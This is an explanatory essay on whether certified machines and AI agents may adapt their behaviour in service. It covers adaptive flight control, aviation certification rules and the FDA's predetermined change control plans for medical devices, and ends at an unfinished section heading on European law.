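# Runtime adaptation and predictable behaviour in certified machines and AI agents

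## What runtime adaptation is and why certification resists it

Runtime adaptation is any lasting change that a system makes to its own behaviour while in service, without a new approval of the changed version. For example, suppose an aircraft loses part of a wing in flight. Its control software can keep using the settings that engineers tested, which suit an intact aircraft, or it can measure how the damaged aircraft responds and retune itself to settings that nobody has tested. Designers and regulators make this choice years earlier, when they decide whether to build the retuning into the software and whether to approve it.

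Many drones stay flyable after such damage, but conventional autopilots are often not robust enough to complete the mission, according to *Robust Adaptive Sliding-Mode Control for Damaged Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Spiller, Kracke and Autenrieb, 2026). The US defence department's research agency, DARPA (2008), announced that an unmanned, reduced-scale F/A-18 had lost most of its right wing in a test and recovered within seconds. Its control system reconfigured itself over the next few minutes, and the aircraft landed on its own. In later tests, FlightGlobal reported in 2010, engineers ejected 80% of the wing and the aircraft still landed.

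It is less clear how much of this was due to the adaptation. Dave Vos of Rockwell Collins, the contractor, told FlightGlobal that the design was 99% deterministic, that the other 1% was adaptive "fine tuning", and that the company could easily leave the adaptive part out. Vos hoped to sell the software and had civil certification in mind, so he had a reason to stress the fixed part. His emphasis suggests that certifiers accept fixed software more readily than adaptive software.

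### Feedback, gain and stability

Engineers use the word "plant" for the system they want to control, which here is the aircraft, with its engines and control surfaces. The controller is an algorithm that compares a measurement of the plant, such as the bank angle, with the desired value and sends a correction to the control surfaces. The correction changes the plant, which changes the next measurement, forming a closed loop. The gain is the number that sets how large a correction the controller makes for a given error.

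A much simplified autopilot shows why the gain matters. Suppose it tries to hold the wings level and makes one correction per time step, moving the ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft) by K times the error. Let b stand for the effectiveness of the ailerons, meaning how many degrees of bank one unit of movement removes in one step. Then

next error = (1 − bK) × present error.

With b = 1 and K = 0.5, the error halves at every step. If damage cuts b to 0.2, the same gain removes only a tenth of the error per step, and the aircraft responds sluggishly to every gust. Raising K to 2.5 restores the halving. But on an undamaged wing, a gain of 2.5 multiplies the error by −1.5 at every step, so a bank of 10 degrees to the left becomes 15 degrees to the right, then 22.5 to the left, and keeps growing.

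That last case is instability. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the online companion to a control textbook, defines a loop as stable when bounded disturbances give bounded errors. For this autopilot, that means keeping bK between 0 and 2. Real aircraft add delays, limits on how far and how fast the surfaces move, and coupling between roll, pitch and yaw. The central difficulty is still that the right gain depends on the plant, so a gain that would save a damaged aircraft can wreck a sound one.

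### Four designs that people confuse

The simplest design is a fixed controller with internal state. A very common type, the PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, adds to the correction described above a term that accumulates past errors. If a damaged wing keeps pulling the aircraft to one side, this term grows until the ailerons hold a constant offset and the error disappears, which the proportional term cannot achieve alone. The controller is still a fixed system, even though from the cockpit it may look as though the autopilot has learned about the damage. Its gains and code are the same as on the day of approval, and only a stored number has changed, under a rule that testers could examine beforehand.

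Gain scheduling goes a step further. Ailerons have more effect at high speed than at low speed, so a single gain rarely suits a whole flight. Engineers work out suitable gains for many flight conditions in advance and store them in a table. The software then picks from the table according to measurements such as airspeed. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does not count this as adaptive. The software only selects among values that engineers have already analysed, which standard software verification methods can handle.

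What the software measures limits gain scheduling. Bernhardsson and Åström explain in *Adaptive Control* that the method depends on a variable that correlates well with the change in the plant. Airspeed correlates well with aileron effectiveness on an undamaged aircraft, but it does not indicate a missing wingtip, so the table will supply the gain for an intact wing. This limit explains Nguyen's assessment in *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation* that scheduled gains are robust when pilots operate the aircraft as intended, but that engineers regard them as less capable outside the normal range of flight.

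An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters using measurements of how the plant responds. In one common design, the software contains a reference model that calculates how the aircraft should respond to each command, and it changes the gains until the real response matches. In the simplified autopilot, an adaptive controller would estimate that b had fallen to 0.2 and raise K to 2.5, even if no engineer had foreseen that kind of damage. It would also raise K to 2.5 if sensor noise made b look like 0.2, causing the growing oscillation on an undamaged wing. Wilkinson and colleagues list fitting to noise and taking too long to settle among the main concerns about adaptive systems. They add that engineers can predict such a system's performance only if they know its learning history.

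The fourth design is a neural network that keeps training in service. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the error on a set of examples. Training can also stop before use. Goodrich and Barron Associates trained a network to convert fuel-tank sensor readings into a fuel level, replacing a very large look-up table, and then fixed its weights. Their analysis had to show that the output could not vary wildly between the points they had tested. Wilkinson and colleagues draw precautions from this case, including disabling the means of updating so that the network cannot become adaptive by accident.

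If updating stays on, the weights keep changing after approval, and a single weight rarely has the physical meaning that a gain has. The regulator calls the frozen network "learned AI" and the one still in training "learning AI". An adaptive controller can also use a learning network to make its adjustments, so the last two designs overlap in practice.

### What an approval covers

Certification is formal confirmation, by a regulator or on its behalf, that a product meets stated safety requirements. Some of these requirements concern the behaviour of the simplified autopilot. US rules for large aeroplanes, for example, require the aeroplane to be stable across its operating range, to return to near its set speed after a disturbance, and to damp certain short oscillations so heavily that they die away almost at once.

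Industry standards fill in how a company shows that it has met such rules. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, describe the sequence. The company lists the functions of the aircraft and works out how bad the failure of each would be. The severity then determines the design assurance level, which is aviation's grade of required rigour:

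| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic |
| B | Hazardous |
| C | Major |
| D | Minor |
| E | No safety effect |

A level sets how much scrutiny the development must receive. It does not measure how often the finished product fails. The same technology can be assigned different levels on different aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could cause loss of control. On an airliner the same failure could kill everyone aboard, so a self-tuning flight controller would ordinarily face the most demanding level.

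Once the level is set, engineers write requirements, check that they are correct and complete, build the system, and gather evidence that it meets them. This evidence applies to one identified version of the system. Configuration control is the record-keeping that ties each review and test result to particular code, hardware and documents. If the manufacturer later wants to change something, ARP4754A, the industry guideline for aircraft systems, calls for an analysis of how the change affects the original safety assessments. The rules class the change as minor or major. Engineers then verify that it has introduced no adverse effects, confirm or revise the analysis, and update the certification documents.

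The retuning controller bypasses that procedure. When it moves K from 0.5 to 2.5, it modifies a flight-critical system within seconds, with no impact analysis or reviewer, and the records still show the approved version.

The code is still the approved version and the rule for adjusting the gain has not changed, so a defender of adaptation can fairly say that the company could have tested the rule. But adjustable parameters can take infinitely many values, even within a narrow range, and Wilkinson and colleagues judge it infeasible to show by review, test or conventional analysis that the system meets every requirement at all of them. Testers also struggle to determine a test's correct output, because it depends on what the system has learned so far.

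A fixed controller also meets endlessly varied sensor readings, so infinite variety alone cannot be the objection to adaptive controllers. For fixed controllers, engineers have stability margins, which cover a whole range of conditions at once. For example, a single calculation shows that the simplified autopilot with K = 0.5 stays stable until the ailerons become four times as effective as expected. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, reports that the standard stability theory for adaptive controllers supplies no such margin, so engineers cannot use it to predict how close a system is to instability. As of January 2018, regulators had certified no adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace.

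Certifiers ask for verifiable predictability, which is the ability to show before use, with stated confidence, that behaviour will stay within stated bounds. People often confuse this with determinism. An adaptive controller can be fully deterministic, in that the same history of sensor readings always leads to the same gains, and still be unpredictable because nobody knows the history in advance. A program whose internal timing varies from run to run can still be predictable enough if every calculation always finishes before its deadline. Wilkinson and colleagues found the word "deterministic" so ambiguous that they dropped it from most of their study.

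Predictability is also different from safety. For example, engineers may be able to show with great confidence that a fixed controller will fail to keep control of an aircraft that has lost half a wing.

### Why a long service life sharpens the choice

Wing damage is sudden and rare, but slower changes affect every airliner over the decades it may fly. Hinges loosen, sensors lose accuracy, and operators adopt routes and procedures that the original team never considered. Drift is any such gradual change, in the environment or in the system's own behaviour, away from what engineers tested.

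Feedback corrects for much of this drift. If wear takes a tenth of the ailerons' effectiveness, the simplified autopilot removes 45% of the error per step instead of 50%, a difference too small to matter to a pilot. Larger drift is harder to deal with. The FAA expects the developer of a frozen AI system to consider, at the outset, the range of operating conditions over the product's whole life, which depends heavily on foresight. The programme that monitors aircraft safety in service deals with departures from that range.

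A fixed system also depends on the knowledge of engineers who will eventually retire or change jobs. They know why a gain was set to 0.5 and which tests it only just passed. Once they leave, a later team has to justify any change from the files, so updating the system may well become harder just as its settings become less suitable.

Self-adjustment can cause problems over a long service life, because the system accumulates years of small adjustments that nobody has reviewed. Nguyen describes one such problem, parameter drift, in which a persistent disturbance of limited size makes an adaptive parameter grow without limit while the control signal stays within bounds. Someone monitoring only that signal could miss the problem.

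### AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model can change its behaviour after release even when its weights are as fixed as those of the fuel gauge. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and its developer normally fixes the weights before release. An agent combines such a model with instructions on what to do and what to avoid, and with tools, which are programs it can run, for example to search the web, edit files or send messages. A surrounding program repeatedly passes text to the model, runs whatever tool the model's output calls for, and adds the result to the next input. Many agents also have a memory, made up of text or files that the agent writes during one task and reads in later ones, so a note written today can alter what the agent does next week.

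There are four competing positions on how to handle runtime adaptation. Most of the aviation industry holds that engineers should finalise a system's behaviour before use and submit every new version for approval. Medical-device regulators will approve certain later changes in advance if the manufacturer specifies what may change and how it will validate each change. Many control engineers would certify the adaptation mechanism itself, given a proof that its adjustments stay within bounds. Others argue that safety requires adaptation, because a machine that cannot adjust to damage or new conditions will fail in situations that an adaptive machine would handle.

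## The case for fixing behaviour before use

The evidence behind an approval describes one version of a system. If an aircraft's software changes itself in service, that evidence no longer describes the software in use. Certifiers who want behaviour fixed before use start their argument from this problem. For example, tests of the simplified autopilot at a gain of 0.5 do not reveal the growing oscillation at 2.5, and a real flight controller has many gains that change together.

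### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose engineers run a system for n hours without a failure and want to know how low its failure rate must be. Let p be the chance of a failure in any one hour, and assume that the hours are independent of each other and typical of real service. The chance of n clean hours is then (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that engineers cannot rule out is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

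(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Running for 3,000 hours without a failure therefore supports, at most, a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours.

US guidance for airliners sets the acceptable rate of a failure according to how severe its worst effect would be. The last column of this table applies the 3/n rule to those rates.

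| Worst effect | Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 340,000 years to log three billion hours, and a test fleet of 1,000 would need more than three centuries. A single failure during the test would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours. The target for major failures is feasible to test, since 100 simulators running continuously would log the required 300,000 hours in about four months.

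Those hours count only for the software version that ran them. If engineers change the software after two billion hours without a failure, they must either show that the change cannot have raised the failure rate or start counting again. An adaptive controller that retunes itself on every two-hour flight never runs any one version for more than two hours, and two hours without a failure cannot rule out a rate of more than one failure an hour.

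No manufacturer flies three billion hours with a fixed autopilot before approval either. Testing cannot be the main evidence against catastrophic failures in any software, so this limit is not by itself a reason to prefer fixed systems. Engineers have to rely on knowledge of the design instead. They trace each requirement into the code, work out what each fault would do, and add independent backups. They can study an adaptive controller's adjustment rule in the same way, but the controller's behaviour also depends on gains that the rule has not yet produced.

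Fixed behaviour also makes it easier to pool evidence from a whole fleet after approval. A fleet of 2,000 identical airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year adds six million hours a year to the record of a single version. A fault that appears on one aircraft is present on all of them, so engineers can correct it everywhere. If each aircraft had instead adapted to its own wear and routes, the fleet would soon consist of 2,000 slightly different systems. Engineers could still pool the hours if they could show that the differences did not matter, but they lack the means to do so. After an accident, investigators would also have to reconstruct the gains that the controller was using at the time, and possibly how it arrived at them.

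### What the software standard assumes

DO-178C is the main industry standard for airborne software, and both the US and European regulators accept it. Developers must meet a number of objectives that depends on the software's design assurance level, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. Most of the objectives concern requirements, reviews and tests, and none requires developers to measure a failure rate.

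Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that such standards rest on the premise that developers have to specify behaviour explicitly, trace it and verify it with deterministic tests. For the simplified autopilot, a requirement might state that each step must remove at least half of the error. A reviewer can find the line of code that multiplies the error by K, and a tester can feed in an error of 10 degrees knowing what the output should be. The reviewer can also trace backwards from code to requirements. A line that corresponds to no requirement may do something nobody intended, and the reviewer can ask for its removal.

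Neural networks break this chain even when their weights never change, because reviewers cannot match individual weights to requirements. Structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, also loses its value. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100%. The FAA adds that engineers may be unable to list the ways a network could go wrong, which weakens the usual analysis of failures and their effects.

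Freezing a network keeps it the same while engineers measure it, although it does not make the network as well understood as ordinary code. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has told companies it wants them to measure, among other things, how closely a trained model's output matches the correct answers, how large an error to expect in use, how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input, and whether the data covered the whole range of valid inputs. The first three are properties of a particular set of weights, so once the weights change, those measurements describe the old model.

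The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach, called learning assurance. Its concept paper (second issue, March 2024) describes what EASA may expect from manufacturers, ahead of formal rules. Learning assurance is planned work to find and correct errors in the training process and to show that the model performs well enough on data it was not trained on. Training takes place on the ground, and only the finished model goes on the aircraft.

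EASA applies the idea of a version strictly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that if a manufacturer changes the computer on which the model runs, it must analyse the effect and work out which parts of the assurance to repeat, even if the weights are the same. It would be inconsistent for the agency to require a fresh analysis for a new processor but not for new weights.

### Learned and learning AI

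The FAA's AI roadmap, published in July 2024, distinguishes learned from learning AI by whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in the operating environment. The wording reflects a concern with responsibility. US aviation regulation relies on a designer who answers for the design, and the FAA insists that an AI system cannot be accountable for anything. It is harder to identify the designer of a controller if it has spent five years adjusting itself on one airline's routes.

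Under the roadmap, learned AI can still improve. A manufacturer may record data in service, train the model further on the ground and send out an update, if it puts each new version through safety assurance. Improvements reach aircraft later than if the network trained itself in flight, but engineers can reject a bad update before any aircraft uses it. The records also help them find faults in the version already flying and judge how urgently to correct them.

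The FAA acknowledges that the need to assure every update limits how often a manufacturer can issue one, and it wants methods of assuring revisions that are proportionate to the change. A slow process can leave a known weakness in service for months. Medical-device regulators have tried to shorten the wait by approving some kinds of change in advance.

The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the assurance has to address the learning itself. It warns that such a system may adapt in ways that worsen its performance, or learn something inaccurate or true only in unusual conditions. It suggests that new regulations may be necessary for active monitoring of performance or for recurrent certification, in which the regulator would renew its approval at intervals.

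Airline pilots learn throughout their careers and have to pass regular checks, but this precedent for recurrent certification may not apply to a controller that keeps learning. The FAA warns against treating AI as if it were human, since automation malfunctions in notably different ways. Examiners know from long experience how pilots' skills decline and which exercises expose it, but they have no comparable knowledge of how a self-training network deteriorates.

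Recurrent certification looks more suitable for slow adaptation, such as compensating for wear, than for emergency recovery. A check every six months might catch a controller that drifts over several years, but it would be too infrequent to protect against the retuning autopilot, which can move from a safe gain to a dangerous one between two gusts.

The roadmap is a plan and does not ban learning AI, but a company that wanted to certify a learning system would have no accepted way to show that it complied with the rules. The FAA calls methods for such systems a lower priority and expects them to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027. It thinks regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned AI within three to five years.

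### An approved method for a fixed network

Collins Aerospace, the successor to the company whose software landed the damaged F/A-18 model, has taken a fixed neural network through the FAA's process. The compact network is used in the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots, and it replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company chose this function because little could go wrong. The function is rated only level D because the pilots decide whether to follow its advice.

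Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's structure, its intended operating conditions, how the company had collected data and trained the network, and how well it met its requirements in tests. The two sides then negotiated an issue paper, a document in which the FAA records how an applicant will deal with a novel certification question. The approved paper specifies the evidence that will show the network complies with existing rules, and it applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

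Although the network was a small part of a larger system, Collins had to meet the same safety benchmarks for it as a supplier of conventional software would at that level.

The function suited this kind of review because there was one finished network to examine, and the older algorithm could presumably supply correct answers for comparison. A version that kept learning might track how each aircraft's fuel consumption rises as its engines age, and give slightly better advice. But the reference answers would then go out of date as the network changed, a difficulty testers also face with adaptive controllers. Collins had no strong reason to take on that difficulty to save a little fuel.

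The agreement shows that the FAA can accept a neural network without new regulations if the network is fixed before use. It provides much less evidence about flight control, where a wrong output moves the aircraft before a pilot can disregard it.

### Europe's proposed rules

EASA has set limits in advance, while the FAA works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under the second issue of its concept paper, EASA would at first accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B, and only if the training took place offline. A manufacturer also cannot use the surrounding system to justify a lower level for the learned component. In conventional designs, manufacturers often do this by pairing a complex component with a simple backup.

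Those limits on criticality already keep learned components out of most of the functions that could save a damaged airliner. The separate restriction on learning in service appears more explicitly in NPA 2025-07, a proposal EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act, the general European law on artificial intelligence. It is still a proposal, and a second one will link it to existing aviation rules.

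EASA told an aviation training trade magazine, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, that for now certified systems may not keep learning while in use. Developers must train models offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. EASA says it drew this boundary deliberately, so that companies can innovate within limits that regulators know how to manage.

Under this scheme, monitoring partly replaces adaptation. Organisations would have to define measurable indicators of performance, watch for deviations and keep records that an investigator can follow. Suppose a camera system for spotting runways performs worse after airports switch to a new type of lighting. An adaptive system might adjust within days. Under EASA's proposal, the operator would notice the decline, the manufacturer would retrain the model with new images, and the aircraft would receive the update only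 after the manufacturer had verified it. Until then, the crew would have to work with a weaker system or switch it off, which is tolerable for a function that assists a pilot but would not be for one that keeps the aircraft in the air.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules in some respects. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot follow their inputs, processing and decisions. Many frozen networks would fail that standard along with the adaptive ones. The association also asks for periodic reassessment, so it evidently does not expect a fixed system to remain acceptable indefinitely.

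EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, the new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts) and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent. The announcement does not mention learning in operation.

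EASA has widened its guidance to include reinforcement learning, but it still proposes that training stop before the system is used. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. All of this can happen in a simulator before the aircraft flies, after which engineers freeze the result, so EASA can accept this training method without accepting systems that adapt in use.

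### The draft industry standard

Companies would normally show compliance through an industry standard, as they do with DO-178C. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on one for machine learning since 2019. Its American number is ARP6983 and its European number is ED-324.

According to the committee's presentation to the FAA, the first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers "non-adaptive" models trained by supervised learning, up to level C. In supervised learning, the training examples come with the correct answers. Developers cannot use the standard for a system that a safety assessment puts at level A or B.

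The committee allows only offline training to limit the risk from online learning, and it caps criticality to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Its presentation also treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Under that rule, a model that has changed itself since its qualification must be examined again before it counts as qualified.

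Leaving adaptive models out of scope does not ban them. A manufacturer could still propose its own method to a regulator, as Collins did for its fixed network, but it would have no agreed standard to follow, and the regulator would have no earlier case to compare it with.

Even this cautious text has been hard to finish. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. They add that the FAA objects to the emphasis on how a model is developed and would prefer more attention to the finished model. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

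### Rules outside aviation

Other industries discourage runtime adaptation less directly. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. It grades them by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The 2010 edition lists two techniques as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards. One is dynamic reconfiguration, in which a computer redistributes its software across the hardware that still works after a fault. The other is using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

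A developer may still use either "not recommended" technique if they can justify the choice to the safety assessor. Neither technique's description quite fits a controller that retunes its gains, so the standard leaves the status of adaptive control open. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software from 2011 until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023, went further and advised against both techniques at all four levels.

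Road-vehicle rules mainly cover updates that the manufacturer sends out. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer must determine before each release whether the update affects an approved system and, if it does, go back to the approval authority. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping relies on the same procedure. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. A driving system that adjusted its own parameters on the road would do so without such a package, so the regulation neither forbids the adjustment nor provides a way to approve it.

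The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09, revised in January 2023) requires a weapon system to go through testing and evaluation again if machine learning changes its operating state. The tests must confirm that the system's safety features still work and that it still operates as intended. The directive does not forbid learning. A weapon that learned occasionally, between missions, could meet the requirement, but one that learned continuously would need a new test before the previous one had finished.

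These rules differ in legal force and scope, so they do not amount to a general ban. The defence directive is closest to the FAA's treatment of learned AI, since both allow a system to change as long as someone tests the result before relying on it.

### Whether the restriction is only a pause

Supporters of adaptation can reply that regulators have only postponed it until better methods exist, and the regulators' own wording supports this. EASA's exclusion applies "at this stage", and the FAA calls learning systems a research topic. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit its limits as assurance techniques improve.

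The published plans are less encouraging about models that adapt in service. EASA describes the third issue of its concept paper as the last under its current roadmap. The standards committee intends to cover more techniques in a second issue of its standard and names reinforcement learning as an example. EUROCAE expects a report on the gaps in that area by the end of June 2027, but lists no document on models that adapt in service. Adaptive flight control still had no civil certification in 2018, after decades of research and flight testing.

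More time alone would not answer the certifiers' argument about versions, because evidence about one set of gains is not evidence about another. Engineers would need a method that covers every version the adaptation could produce, such as a proof that the gains can never leave a safe range, or a verified monitor that takes over when the aircraft nears a limit. The regulator would then approve the adjustment rule and its bounds, which would stay fixed. The FAA allows for this when it asks for assurance of the learning itself. On this reading, the case for fixed behaviour puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, who has to show that the adaptation is safe before anyone depends on it.

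The certifiers' case is weakest at the lower levels of criticality. The failure-rate arithmetic and the fear of catastrophe explain why regulators keep adaptive systems out of levels A and B, but not why the draft standard also excludes them at level D, where a failure has minor effects and a few months of testing could support the claimed failure rate. The committee's concern about novelty also applies at level D, but the FAA wants the industry to gain experience with AI in low-risk uses, and recommends experimental aircraft and small drones for this. If the standard excludes adaptive systems even from minor functions, companies will have little reason to build them and regulators will have little chance to learn how they fail.

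Certifiers must also consider the accidents that a fixed system fails to prevent. EASA told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but acknowledged that some applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the proposed third issue, a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. This reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, so a self-tuning flight controller on an airliner could not ordinarily use it.

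## The case for approving changes in advance

Medical-device regulators share aviation's concern about untested versions, but they do not always review each one before release. Instead, a regulator can approve once, in advance, the changes a manufacturer may make, the test each changed version must pass, and the limits every version must stay within.

The time saved matters most for systems that change often. According to *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, repeating the validation for every major update is a minor problem for models that developers retrain occasionally, but a major one for models that learn in or near real time.

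Advance approval addresses the certifiers' argument about versions, because every new version still gets its own test results. The regulator gives up seeing those results before release. In return, the manufacturer has to commit to a test before it knows how the new version will score, so it cannot retrain its model and then pick the measure that makes it look best. In this respect, advance approval may be stricter than an ordinary review.

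### The three parts of a plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls this arrangement a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer need not file a supplement to its original application for a change consistent with the plan, if the device remains safe and effective.

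The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details, and the August 2025 reissue, under the same title, recommends the same three parts. The guidance is not legally binding. Plans are optional, so a manufacturer can still apply separately for each change.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists every planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Typical changes are retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients underrepresented in the original data. No change may alter the device's intended use.

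The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. The manufacturer has to keep its test data out of the training process, since a model can score well on cases it has already seen without improving on new ones. It also has to set the pass mark beforehand. If a new version misses the mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The FDA makes one exception, allowing a repeat test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if a server crashed during the test, but it leaves the manufacturer to judge what counts as unrelated.

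The third part is the impact assessment. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consulting firm's transcript of the original document, lists what it should contain. For each change, the manufacturer compares the unmodified device with a version that has only that change, and discusses the benefits and risks. It also explains how the protocol's tests deal with those risks, how one change affects another, and what the combined effect of all the changes is. The manufacturer writes the assessment before making any of the changes, so it has to predict their combined effect.

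FDA officials have urged companies to keep plans narrow. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *PCCPs* that Jessica Paulsen, a senior official in the agency's digital health centre, advised companies to include only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and to describe them in enough detail for reviewers to be confident they are safe. A company does not have to carry out the changes it planned. Paulsen's colleague Sonja Fulmer told the regulatory affairs society RAPS that a plan is "not set in stone", and that a company can ask to change its protocol through a new submission.

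### One device through an update

The FDA illustrates the process with six examples of hypothetical devices, which Innolitics reproduces. One is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. False alarms lead staff to ignore real ones, so the approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to produce fewer false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it catches, must not fall more than a set margin below that of the original device.

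The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose that the original device catches 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer collects new data, retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 real episodes, of which it catches 900. The score is again 90%, but chance affects any such score, so the manufacturer works out a 95% confidence interval:

90% ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 90% ± 1.9 points.

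The lower end of the interval is 88.1%, just above the 88% limit, so the new version passes on sensitivity. This treats the original 90% as exact, and a real analysis would allow for uncertainty in that figure too. With only 200 episodes, the same score would have an interval of ± 4.2 points and the version would fail.

If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users, files the evidence in its own records and releases the new version without making a submission to the FDA.

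In a variation on this example, the manufacturer notices that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can offer the feature. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, which is a change on its approved list, but has to use a different source of correct answers from the one in its protocol. The company still needs a new submission, because the approval covers the method as well as the change.

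If a manufacturer changes a device in breach of the plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seek to seize it or get a court order against its sale. StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, an engineering firm's summary of the August 2025 version of the guidance, confirms that changes outside the plan still need review.

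### Automatic and local updates

In the intensive care example, people at the manufacturer retrain the model, read the results and decide to release it. The device does not change itself, so this is not runtime adaptation. It resembles the FAA's treatment of learned AI, except that approval comes earlier.

The guidance also covers devices whose software updates their models automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The manufacturer has to state whether each change will be automatic, manual or a mixture, and how often it expects updates, from once a year or less to continuously. The agency suggests that "boundaries or guardrails" limiting automatic updates may help its review, but it does not say what suitable guardrails would be. It promises to "consider" such plans and recommends that manufacturers discuss them with its staff first. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025),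 an agency scientist confirmed that the guidance applies to these devices and repeated the advice to consult early.

Manufacturers also have to say whether a change will be the same on every device or differ by hospital or patient and, if it differs, what local conditions justify the difference. The plan for the ventilator software, for example, allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition at particular sites and install the result only at those sites.

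None of the six examples involves a device that retrains itself, and the intensive care test suggests why that would be difficult. Someone has to establish which of the 1,000 episodes were real, often by having clinicians review the records. An automatic system would need to get correct answers without human help. Adapting to one hospital makes the shortage of data worse, since a single intensive care unit may take years to record 1,000 episodes. The manufacturer might never have enough local cases to show that a retrained version is better for that hospital's patients, even if it is.

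### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers thought that low use might be a missed opportunity to improve devices, and that unidentified barriers were probably discouraging manufacturers.

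Other figures are higher. The technology firm IntuitionLabs repeats an estimate that 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025 came with a plan, which would fit the three-year average if the use of plans has been growing. The trade publication Medtech Insight, on a page headed *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices*, puts the total at about 107 devices. Its count may cover a different period or include devices without AI, since the law allows plans for any kind of device. One of the latest devices on its list, PathAI's AISight Dx, manages digital pathology images.

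None of these counts distinguishes devices that update themselves from those whose manufacturers release each update, so the number that learn continuously is unknown. If the 43 plans are representative, at most about one AI device in twenty could be learning continuously under a plan, and the true share is probably far smaller.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues looked for public information on the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of an update. They found all four for 72% of the 43 devices. For the rest, a hospital might not be able to find out how much its device could change from the version it bought.

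### European law on systems that keep learning

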